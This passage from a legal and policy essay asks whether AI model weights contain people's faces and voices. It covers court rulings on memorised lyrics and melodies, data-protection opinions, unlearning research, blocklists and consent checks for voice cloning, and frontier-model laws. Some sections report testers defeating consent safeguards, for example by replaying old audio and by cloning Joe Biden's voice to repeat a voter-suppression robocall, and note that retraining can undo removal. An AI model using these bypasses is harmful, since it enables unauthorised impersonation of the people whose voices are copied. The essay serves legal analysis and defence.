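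Its main argument concerned tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. A model might split the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts how likely one fragment is to follow another, so "Mü" may lead to "ller" in one context and to "he" in another, forming "Mühe", the German word for effort. None of these fragments refers to Mia Müller. The authority contrasted them with information the EU's Court of Justice had treated as personal data, such as vehicle identification numbers and exam answers, which point to a particular person or something that belongs to them.

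The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from language models. It thought such attacks took too much effort to count as reasonable means, and that some might be illegal. One research team had estimated that an attack cost only $200, but the authority replied that this figure covered 25 million queries and left out the experts' time and the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

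On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure only for a system's inputs and outputs. A company also does nothing wrong by using a model that someone else trained unlawfully, whereas the Board would expect it to have checked whether the training was lawful.

The argument that weights contain only fragments would also imply that a diary on a laptop isn't about its author, because none of its letters refers to anyone on its own. The order of the letters makes the diary about its author, and weights should likewise be judged together. Hamburg's stronger argument is that most of what a model learns concerns language in general rather than individuals. This is probably true for most people whose names appear in the training data, but not for the film star. If typing her name into an image model is enough to get her face, no expert attack is needed. Hamburg's paper also did not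 cover image or voice models.

Later guidance has moved away from Hamburg's position. Jambert and De Cicco write that national regulators must take the "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Germany's federal commissioner for data protection stated in July 2025 that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word, and announced a public consultation on the problem (BfDI, 2025).

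The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether model weights are personal data, but in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) it held that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another who has no reasonable way to identify the people concerned. A company that buys an unlabelled voice model might therefore argue that the weights are not personal data in its hands. That argument seems weak when the voice belongs to a famous singer, since anyone who knows her voice can identify her by listening.

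### Copies of songs and photographs

Judges have faced a similar question about copyrighted works. Two judgments issued a week apart in November 2025 seem to contradict each other.

In Munich, the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself an act of reproduction, separate from the reproduction in ChatGPT's answers (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, 2025). For the memorised lyrics, the model often gave each next token a probability close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. This is a good answer to Hamburg, because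 a chain of fragments that almost always comes out in the same order is hard to distinguish from a stored text.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. It dismissed GEMA's personality rights claims, but those concerned altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the wrong people, so the ruling does not address likeness. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

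In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any of it had taken place in Britain, but it continued to argue that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy. Copies that had existed only while Stability was making the model were not enough, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

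The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA argued that the models had stored its lyrics, and it submitted their outputs as proof. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. The London judge was asked whether a model could be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work, and she ruled that it could not.

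She gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*) and does not appear to have ruled yet.

#### The Suno judgment

The Munich court extended its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, when GEMA largely won a case against the song generator Suno. According to Conventus Law, GEMA proved that the model had memorised six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA entered the lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about the melody. It repeated each prompt between four and 176 times, until Suno produced something close to the original tune.

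Suno blamed the user, who had typed in the full lyrics. The judges replied that the same words fit many different melodies, so if the original melody came back, it could only have come from the model. They would have taken a different view of prompts that pushed the model towards a particular result, but repeating an open-ended prompt does not do that.

Suno also argued that its weights were too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court found this irrelevant because GEMA had claimed only that the model contained six songs. The court also held that a copy did not have to be exact. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail that listeners can't hear, and to a type of JPEG file in which the information about a picture is scattered. Suno can still appeal.

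#### Memorisation as copying

A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann made the theoretical case for this position in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024). As MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* summarises their argument, a model has memorised a work if querying it can reconstruct a near-exact copy. Memorisation is therefore a property of the model, not of the prompt, and exists before anyone asks for the work and whether or not anyone intends to extract it. By this reasoning, if a short request brings back a whole song, the song must have been in the weights in some form.

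Critics answer that nobody can read a song in a model's weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* describes a finished model as a compressed statistical representation of patterns in the data. But nobody can read a song in the numbers of an MP3 file either. A better objection is that an MP3 plays the same song every time, whereas a model may produce it only occasionally.

Suppose a model returns a melody in one out of every 176 attempts on average. The chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

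1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success in each attempt. With p = 1/176, somebody who tries 176 times has about a 63% chance of success. At ten cents a song, an invented price, this would cost $17.60. That is a lot of trouble for one listener, who could stream the original. But Suno had 2.2 million visitors in a single month of 2024, so the court concluded that even rare copies would reach the public.

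Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a work only if the work is easy to extract. They don't find this satisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the main cases. Under that test, lyrics that a model reproduces after a simple request would probably count as a copy, while a melody that takes 176 attempts might not. The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training but left open whether the weights were copies under that law.

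The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. In the court's first case on generative AI, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges on 3 November 2026 that the questions about training were inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026)).

### From a song to a person

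Even a complete victory for GEMA would do little for the film star. An image model can draw her in new scenes without reproducing any photograph it was trained on, and if it had memorised one, the claim would usually belong to the photographer. Data protection law fits her case better because it applies to information that relates to a person, whether or not anyone copied a work.

A court could still use the Munich court's method of proof to decide whether a resemblance was learned in training or arose some other way. If a user types only the star's name and gets her face, the face must have come from the model. But if the user describes her eyes, jaw and hair in detail, or uploads a photograph, the likeness may have come from the user.

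### Four tests for a duty on weights

Lawmakers who want to place a duty on the weights need to decide which weights it covers. They could choose any of four tests:

1. **Recovery.** Somebody can obtain information about the person from the weights by reasonably likely means. This is the EDPB's test for most models.
2. **Capability.** The model can produce a replica of the person, wherever the information comes from. Minnesota uses a version of this test for nudified images.
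3. **Design.** The maker built the model to reproduce the person. The EDPB's rule on voice mimics and the first NO FAKES test both work this way.
4. **Marketing.** The supplier promotes the model as a way to reproduce the person.

The table applies them to the four ways of copying someone, and to an adapter whose maker has merged it into a larger model.

| Route | Recovery | Capability | Design | Marketing |
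|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Learned in training:** a film star in a general-purpose image model | Yes, if her name brings up her face | Yes | No | Only if the developer advertises her |
| **2. Adapter:** a file trained on one singer | Yes | Yes, with the base model | Yes | Yes, unless the listing hides whose voice it is |
| **2. Merged adapter:** the same singer inside a larger model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but harder to prove | Only if the supplier mentions her |
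| **3. Reference conditioning:** a voice cloner used on a private person | No, the information is in the clip | Yes | No | No |
| **4. Description or chance:** an invented voice that resembles an actor | No, if it is a coincidence | Yes, after enough attempts | No | Only if the supplier points out the resemblance |

A test based on whether a model can reproduce a person covers far too much. A voice cloner that needs only a short clip can copy almost anyone who speaks, so its developer would owe a duty to nearly everybody alive. The test also treats a hospital's speech software the same as an adapter that a fan trained to imitate someone without permission. It makes sense only for a narrow class of harmful material and with a defence for careful developers, as in the EU's ban on sexual images.

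Testing whether a person's likeness can be recovered from the weights is more precise, but it favours the famous, since it protects a film star whose face a model has learned and not a teacher whose voice somebody clones from a short clip. A model's result can also change after release, because the EDPB told regulators to take account of technological developments. A model that counts as anonymous today might not once somebody finds a better way to extract data from it.

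But recovery deals well with a company that offers 500 celebrity voices through one ordinary voice model. The company stores a numerical summary of each voice, and that summary is information about the celebrity however the company arranges its files or describes its service.

A test based on what a model was designed to do fits the adapter best, even one labelled "country voice 7", and rightly excludes a general voice cloner. But design is hard to prove when a fan merges the adapter into a larger model, because the fan can then deny having built anything to copy the singer. If the base model is public, an expert may be able to subtract its weights from the merged file to recover the adapter's changes, then test whether they produce the singer's voice. This is harder if the fan has also changed the weights in other ways.

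A test based on marketing is the easiest to prove, because a single advertisement may be enough evidence. It is also the easiest to avoid, because a supplier can delete the singer's name from its marketing.

The best trigger for a duty on the file itself is therefore whether it was designed to reproduce a person, and marketing can also be used to prove that. The recovery test should cover stored profiles of particular people. It could also support a lighter duty on general-purpose models, such as blocking reproductions of a film star when she asks. The ability to reproduce someone should not be enough on its own, so people copied from a short clip would have no claim over the weights and would have to rely on the rules for users, publishers and hosted services.

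### What the duty would require

The mildest rule would forbid anyone who holds the file from distributing it. This would suit a researcher who has trained an adapter to study a singer's technique, since the research could continue and nobody else would get her voice. The singer would still depend on the researcher to keep the file secure.

The law could require a company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers to control access. If the film star objected, the company could refuse requests for her face without changing the weights. A stricter law could require the company to alter the model so that it no longer produces her likeness, which raises the question of whether anyone can do that reliably.

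Deletion is the strictest option, and how much is lost depends on the model. A fan who deletes an adapter loses only a small file, while a company that deletes a large image model because of one film star loses everything else the model can do. The EDPB told regulators to consider the seriousness of the violation, the amount of personal data, the cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. On those criteria, deletion would be an ordinary remedy for an adapter but a very unusual one for a general-purpose model.

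#### The Everalbum order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already made companies delete models. Its best-known such order came in 2021 against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them. Everalbum also used some of its users' photographs to develop face-recognition technology for business customers.

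The order required Everalbum to delete the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts, the face embeddings it had made without users' express consent, and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos.

The FTC has used this remedy several times since. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it reached similar settlements with the camera company Ring, over customers' private videos, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops.

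These orders are useful precedents because the FTC did not have to prove that a model contained anyone's face. It objected to how the companies had obtained or used the data, and deletion stopped them from keeping the benefit. Under American copyright law, a court can similarly order the destruction of infringing copies and of "other articles" that people can use to make them, so a judge might order a company to destroy a model without deciding whether the weights are a copy.

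The companies in these precedents all settled, so no judge had to rule on a challenge to the remedy. None of the cases involved a generative model or one person's data in a model trained on data from millions of people. A developer that trained on public recordings without deceiving anyone could argue that the FTC's reasoning does not apply.

### Why open weights defeat recall

An order to delete a model works if the company has the only copies. Everalbum, for example, could find its copies by searching its own computers. A developer that has published its weights can delete its own copy, but the order does not bind the people who downloaded them.

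European law contains a duty that resembles a recall. A company that erases personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB noted that this duty may apply when a developer has supplied a model to another company. A developer that sold its model to 12 businesses can write to each of them, but one that let anybody download the weights without registering usually doesn't know whom to contact.

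The developer also cannot disable the copies remotely. A company that hosts a model can replace it for every customer at once, but downloaded weights keep working even without an internet connection. Users also merge models, train them further and round the weights to save space, so a search for exact copies would miss many files that still reproduce the singer.

Recalling a model that people have already downloaded would fail even if almost everyone complied. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded it and 99% of them delete it when asked. A hundred people would still have copies, and any one of them could upload it again. Those hundred are likely to include the people most determined to misuse it.

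Copyright law may treat hosted and downloadable models very differently. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability brought the weights into Britain only for the downloadable version of its model, while the web version ran on servers abroad. If Getty wins its appeal, Stability could presumably avoid liability by offering only the web version. That would make the model easier to control, although the import rule isn't meant to ensure that models can be recalled. Under the Munich approach, OpenAI could obey the order against storing lyrics in Germany by moving the model to servers in another country. If it had published the weights, everyone in Germany who downloaded them would presumably be copying the lyrics too, and it would be impractical for GEMA to sue them all.

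A duty covering open weights therefore has to apply before the developer publishes them. Before release, a developer could prompt the model with the names of a few thousand well-known people, check whose faces appear and decide what to do about them. After release, a court can still order the main sharing sites to remove the weights. That would stop many casual users from finding them but would not affect anyone who already has a copy.

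## Whether a person can be removed from a model or blocked

A law that requires a company to stop its model from copying someone assumes that the company can. Engineers can change the model itself, or leave it unchanged and control what users put in and get out. Voice cloners are the hardest models to change, because they can copy people whose recordings they never trained on.

### Making a voice cloner forget a speaker

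Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces certain content. Kim, Kim and colleagues (*Do Not Mimic My Voice*, 2025) were apparently the first to try it on individual voices in a voice-cloning model. They used VoiceBox, a speech model that copies a speaker from a three-second clip, and trained it on about 50,000 hours of English from 7,000 speakers. They picked ten of those speakers at random to unlearn, and set aside five of each one's roughly 20 minutes of recordings for testing.

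Their method depends on the fact that VoiceBox reads a text in a random voice if nobody gives it a clip. The retraining worked like this:

1. The researchers gave the original model a sentence without a clip, and it produced the sentence in a random voice.
2. They gave a copy of the model the same sentence with a clip of one of the ten speakers, and adjusted the copy's weights to bring its output closer to the random voice.
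3. They mixed in ordinary training on other speakers, about 80% of the examples, so that the copy would keep its general ability to clone.

As an alternative, the researchers also trained a new model from scratch without the ten speakers. The table shows the results. Similarity is the cosine score between the embeddings of the clip and the generated speech.

| Model | Similarity to the ten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word errors, other speakers |
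|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Trained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.3% |
| Retrained to forget the ten | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.5% |

Real recordings of two different people had an average similarity of 0.09, and the middle half of those scores ran from 0.02 to 0.17. The retrained model's imitations were therefore about as close to the ten speakers as a stranger's voice might be. Twenty-five listeners also rated the likeness to the forgotten speakers low, at 1.28 on a five-point scale, down from 4.44.

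The model still cloned other people's voices almost as well as before, even those that sounded rather like one of the ten. A cruder method that Kim and colleagues tested also brought similarity down to 0.179, but by producing noise, with a word error rate of 47% for the forgotten speakers.

The method also worked on a speaker who was not in the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. Most people who want protection from voice cloning will also be absent from the training data. But "forgetting" is an odd word for this, since the model had never learned the voice. The retraining taught the model to respond differently to that voice, so the new weights may hold information about the speaker that the old ones did not.

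Later results were much less encouraging. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) applied the same method to a newer open model, F5-TTS, using Kim and colleagues' published code. After 430 hours of training on two graphics cards, similarity to the speakers the model was meant to forget fell only from 0.657 to 0.510. Similarity to other speakers fell almost as much, from 0.678 to 0.549. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have found the best settings for this one. Even so, a regulator should not assume that a technique that works on one voice model will work on the next.

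Their own method, TruS, does not change the model's weights. The service keeps a list of embeddings of people who have opted out. When a user supplies a clip of someone on the list, the software compares the model's internal activity with its average activity for 30 other speakers and removes much of the difference. Nobody has to retrain the model when a person joins the list, and other users' clones do not change. For people outside the training data, the clone's similarity to the real voice fell from 0.668 to 0.488. If the two teams' scores are comparable, 0.488 is still closer to the score for a second recording of the same person than to the score for a stranger.

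### Filtering the training data

Kim and colleagues' second model confirms that filtering does little against a voice cloner. It has more to offer against an image model that draws a film star when a user types her name. A developer would go through these steps:

1. List every name and spelling that captions might use for her.
2. Search the captions and remove the pictures that match.
3. Run face recognition over the remaining pictures to find her where the caption does not name her.
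4. Train the model, then prompt it with her name to check the result.

The first step is easy to get wrong if a filter searches for only one version of a person's name. A filter for "Thandiwe Newton" alone would have missed about 99% of the actress's named pictures in Verma and colleagues' data, because nearly all of them used her earlier professional name, Thandie.

The third step can tolerate mistakes. If a developer has two billion pictures and the software wrongly flags one in a million, the developer loses 2,000 pictures of other people, which will make no noticeable difference to the model. The same error rate can cause much more trouble when the software is used to decide which customers to turn away.

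### Removing a face from an image or video model

One way to make a trained model unlearn a named person is to teach it to draw someone anonymous instead. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers generated 64 pictures of Angelina Jolie from 64 prompts. They edited each picture using the same prompt with "a woman" in place of her name, and trained the model on the resulting pairs. They then generated pictures from 64 other prompts and used celebrity-recognition software to test whether she still appeared.

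The main difficulty is that faces have a lot in common, so removing one can damage others. *EraseSAE* (2026) gives an example from video. When an older method, *VideoEraser* (2025), removed Donald Trump, he scored only 3% on celebrity-recognition software. But the score for preserving other celebrities was 52%. Someone who asked that model for a different politician would often have got an unrecognisable face.

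Newer methods can remove one person with less effect on others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures how much a removal changes pictures of other people, using a statistical distance where zero means no change. After Bruce Lee was removed, the distance for pictures of Tom Cruise was 5.89, compared with 13.11 for an earlier method. *T2VUnlearning* (2025) removed one of five public figures at a time from several video models and generated videos from 30 prompts for each person. One of the models, HunyuanVideo, could still produce the other four almost as well as before.

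These experiments are small compared with what a law might require. Removing one face while preserving four others doesn't show what would happen if 5,000 actors asked to be removed. According to *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025), some methods can remove hundreds of concepts at once, but developers still have to balance thorough removal against the quality of the model's other output.

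Researchers have also adapted unlearning to image generators that copy a face from a photograph. *IREU* (2026) retrains only the image encoder, the part that turns the photograph into an embedding. The generator then produces a different face when given a protected person's photograph, while other people's photographs should work as before. *PIU* (2026) changes a few layers of Arc2Face, a generator that works directly from face embeddings. Both approaches require knowing whom to protect, so they do nothing for a private person who has not come forward.

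### How durable removal is

A model that no longer draws someone on request may still hold the information needed to do so. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) examined whether erasure methods remove material from a model or only keep the model from producing it. It found that more thorough methods did more damage to unrelated content.

Further training can undo removal. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites experiments by George and colleagues in which training on other subjects brought back erased content with every erasure method they examined. People who download open models often train them further to add a drawing style or a product, so a removed face could return without anyone intending it. These experiments used image models, and the results for voices could differ.

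Removal lasts longer when the developer keeps control of the model. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its video method resists attempts to recover erased content when the "protected pipeline remains intact". A company can keep the pipeline intact on its own servers, but not on a computer someone else controls.

A court that orders unlearning should therefore ask for evidence from tests, and ask for it again whenever the company updates the model.

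### Refusing names

The simplest control on a hosted service is to check each prompt against a list of protected names before passing it to the model. The company can block a person's name the same day that person objects.

A list of blocked names doesn't stop a user who describes a star without naming her, and it may block a customer who shares her name. It is also nearly useless against voice cloning, since a user can upload a clip without typing anyone's name.

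They also don't deal well with voices that users create from a description. OpenAI lets any customer of its developer service make a voice this way without a consent recording. It tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person and warns that the voices may not be unique. A name filter would not catch a voice that resembles an actor's by coincidence.

### Matching faces and voices

To block a particular voice whatever the user types, a service has to recognise it:

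1. The protected person supplies a recording, and the service stores its embedding.
2. When a user uploads a clip to clone, the service computes an embedding of that too.
3. The service compares the new embedding with every one on the list.
4. If any score reaches a chosen threshold, it refuses the request.

A service can check photographs in the same way. It can also check generated pictures and speech before the user receives them, which would catch a resemblance whether it came from training, an adapter or chance.

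ElevenLabs runs a voice blocklist called "No-Go Voices", which covers hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities, according to its *An update on our preparation for elections*. It is harder to find out how well the blocklist works. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked the company what percentage of attempts to clone a blocked voice it stopped in real time, and how many users had succeeded.

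#### How many lawful users would a blocklist refuse?

Recognition software that is accurate for one comparison can be useless for searching a long list. *De-AntiFake* (2025) used a speaker-recognition system with an equal error rate of 1.6%, which means that, at one threshold, the system wrongly matches 1.6% of pairs of different speakers and misses 1.6% of genuine matches.

Suppose a service protects N people and each comparison has a false-match rate of f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the service refuses a user who is cloning an unlisted voice is

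R = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f at 1.6% and 500 protected people, R is 99.97%. The service would turn away practically everybody.

To reduce false matches, a voice filter would have to use a stricter threshold, which would let more of the protected voices through. Kim and colleagues' scores for real recordings give a rough idea of the trade-off. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.50 produces about one false match in 10,000 comparisons and misses about 13% of genuine matches. Raising it to 0.62 reduces false matches to about one in a million but misses almost 40% of genuine ones.

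The table shows how many of 100,000 lawful users each threshold would refuse, assuming that each user clones one voice.

| People on the blocklist | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,900 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 63,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | All of them | 63,000 |

These figures are only illustrative. Kim and colleagues measured 100 pairs of each kind, which is too few to show how often rare matches occur. A service could also match voices more accurately with longer recordings or better software. Some people sound like many others, so the false matches would fall on fewer users than the formula implies. But each addition to the list would still create another chance of refusing an innocent user.

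The 500-person list is workable at the higher threshold if the company accepts that many attempts to clone a celebrity will get through. The million-person list is unworkable at either threshold. A right to be blocked on request might therefore work well while only celebrities used it but fail once ordinary people did.

A mistaken refusal is also harder to get around for voices than for pictures. A customer whose invented character happens to resemble a blocked actress can generate another face, but a man who happens to sound like a blocked politician will fail every time he tries to clone his own voice. Requesting proof of consent when the system finds a match would be better than refusing automatically.

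#### A biometric record of everyone

Matching can protect only people whose faces or voices the service has on file, so the service would need a biometric record of everybody to protect everybody.

Embeddings of eight billion people's voices would fit on one hard drive, taking up about 6.1 terabytes at the 768 bytes per voice that ZONOS3-Mini uses. The obstacles are collecting the recordings, keeping the names attached and deciding who could search them. A government or a stalker could use the same list to identify a speaker in an anonymous recording.

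A leaked blocklist could also help people make the copies it was meant to prevent. ZONOS3-Mini generates speech from the 192 numbers that represent a speaker, so a blocklist in that format would contain what the model needs to imitate every person on it. People can't replace their voice after a leak the way they can replace a password.

Privacy law would also make a blocklist harder to run. A blocklist exists to identify people, so the GDPR's stricter rule on biometric data would apply. A company could ask an actor for explicit consent when she signs up, but it would find it much harder to justify adding millions of people who had never heard of the service. It would also be analysing the voice in every lawful upload, including the voices of people who wanted nothing to do with the list.

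Unlearning has the same problem on a smaller scale. Kim and colleagues used about 15 minutes of speech from each person for retraining, far more than cloning a voice requires. A private person might reasonably hesitate to send that much to a voice-cloning company to have their voice removed from its model.

### Checking consent

A consent check tests whether the person in the clip is the one who has just agreed to the cloning. This takes only one comparison, however many people want protection, so the service does not need a list of everyone else. With an equal error rate of 1.6%, it would wrongly reject about 1,600 of 100,000 honest speakers, who could record themselves again.

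In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies took no basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). NBC Miami gives the results for each product:

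- **ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo** asked the user only to tick a box confirming that the speaker had agreed.
- **Resemble AI** required a live recording, but the testers easily got past this by playing existing audio from a computer.
- **Descript** required a recording of a specific consent statement, which was harder to fake.

A clone cost $5 or less with each of the six products. The test shows which safeguards existed, but not how often people misused the products.

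A year before this result, Resemble's chief executive, Ahmed (2024), told the Senate that the company blocked users if the voice in the consent clip did not match the voice they wanted to clone. An old recording of the victim will pass that check, so the service also has to check that the speaker is saying something new.

According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), sent to regulators in July, Speechify's website displayed a script for the speaker to read but accepted any words. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that told people in New Hampshire not to vote.

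Two months later, Speechify introduced a proper check for software developers who use its cloning service. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes how it works:

1. The developer enters the speaker's name, and Speechify issues a phrase that works once and soon expires.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud.
3. Speechify transcribes the recording and compares the words with the phrase.
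4. It also checks that the recording and the sample come from the same speaker, and refuses to make the clone if either check fails.

The company stopped accepting the old declaration of consent on 23 September 2026. It gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered cloning without a check "a safety liability". Voices already cloned still work. The document doesn't establish whether the consumer website also changed.

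Other companies' documents describe different arrangements.

| Company | What it requires | Where this applies |
|---|---|---|
| Speechify | A new phrase, read by the person whose voice is being cloned | Its service for developers |
| OpenAI | A fixed consent sentence, in the same voice as the sample | Voices made from recordings, for approved customers only |
| Microsoft | A statement giving the speaker's name and the company that will use the voice | Its "personal voice" service |
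| ElevenLabs | Technological verification of the voice | Its Professional Voice Cloning tool |

A new phrase is better for verifying a speaker than a fixed one, because nobody can have a recording of it in advance. OpenAI uses a fixed phrase but partly makes up for this by choosing its customers. ElevenLabs mentions verification only for its professional tool, which suggests that its quicker cloning relies more on the blocklist and on the contact and payment details it collects.

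OpenAI's consent sentence allows OpenAI to make a synthetic voice but does not mention the customer who will use it, whereas Microsoft's has the speaker name the company. Neither sentence describes how the voice will be used, which a licence under the NO FAKES Act would have to do, so passing either check would not by itself prove that a published replica was authorised.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* acknowledges that someone could defeat any spoken check by using another speech system to generate the required sentence in the victim's voice. Free open cloners therefore make the checks on commercial services less reliable. A check still stops casual misuse and leaves evidence against a user who faked the recording, but it should not give a company complete immunity.

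### What still works after the weights are public

A hosted service can use any of these measures. Once the weights are public, only changes to the model itself remain in place.

| Measure | Which copies it can prevent | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| **Filtering training data** | Those learned in training | Lasts until somebody trains the model on the person |
| **Unlearning** | Those of people the developer chose to remove | May fail after further training |
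| **Suppressing a voice during generation** | Those of people on a list | Users can leave it out |
| **Refusing names** | Those requested by name | Users can leave it out |
| **Matching uploads and outputs** | Those of people on a list, by any route | Users can leave it out |
| **Checking consent** | Those made from a clip of someone who has not agreed | Users can leave it out |

Careful filtering is worth requiring for an open image model because it can stop the model from producing a film star's likeness on request, and users cannot simply switch it off. The developer of an open voice cloner has no equivalent, because filtering hardly affects what the model can copy, and unlearning works only for people who have supplied recordings and is not guaranteed to last. Nobody currently knows how the developer could comply with a law that required protecting everyone's voice after release.

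## What a likeness rule would mean for governing other capabilities

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Others may be able to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Lawmakers can regulate the people who misuse such models, the tools made for misuse, or every model that has these abilities. They have already faced that choice with faces and voices, so likeness law might serve as a precedent. But the European Union, California and New York have also passed laws on the most capable models, and those laws work very differently from likeness law.

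### Laws on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. The Commission is reviewing this figure, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

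The developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) adds that the developer must report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

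California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a simpler trigger. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a "frontier model" as one designed for general use and trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who releases one must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk".

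That term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit an act such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
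- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers expert help with a biological weapon even if a person directs every step, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts largely on its own. An attack by a criminal who uses a model as an assistant would therefore usually fall outside the definition, however much damage it caused.

New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state.

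Neither state prohibits a model from having a particular capability. A company may release a model that could help someone make a weapon, as long as the company publishes the required assessments, follows its own plan and makes no misleading statements about the risk. The European duty to mitigate is stricter, but it still lets the developer decide much of the method.

### The rules compared

| | NO FAKES Act, purpose-built tools | EU AI Act, systemic risk | California and New York |
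|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Design, lack of other commercial use, or marketing | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million |
| **Who can enforce it** | The person copied, another right holder or sometimes a record company | The European Commission | The state attorney general |
| **Timing** | Once somebody offers the tool to the public | During development, at release and in use | At or before release, and during internal use |
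| **Required knowledge** | That the tool is of the prohibited kind | None, because the developer has to test | None, because the developer has to assess the risk |
| **Remedy** | Damages, court orders and removal by hosting sites | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Civil penalties |
| **Open weights** | Same rule as for other products | Same systemic-risk duties as for closed models | Same duties as for closed models |

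The NO FAKES Act covers specialised tools and protects general-purpose models, while California's and New York's laws cover only large general-purpose models. A small program built only to write malware would probably be lawful to release under all of these laws, since it doesn't reproduce anyone's likeness or voice and takes too little computing power to train to fall under the state laws.

Specialised models such as voice cloners can fall far below the thresholds. Engineers often estimate the operations used in training as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which can be pieces of speech as well as text. ZONOS3-Mini has 886 million weights, and its developers trained it on 6.1 million hours of speech. If each second of speech made 50 tokens, one pass through the data would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1/1,700 of the European threshold and 1/17,000 of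 the American one.

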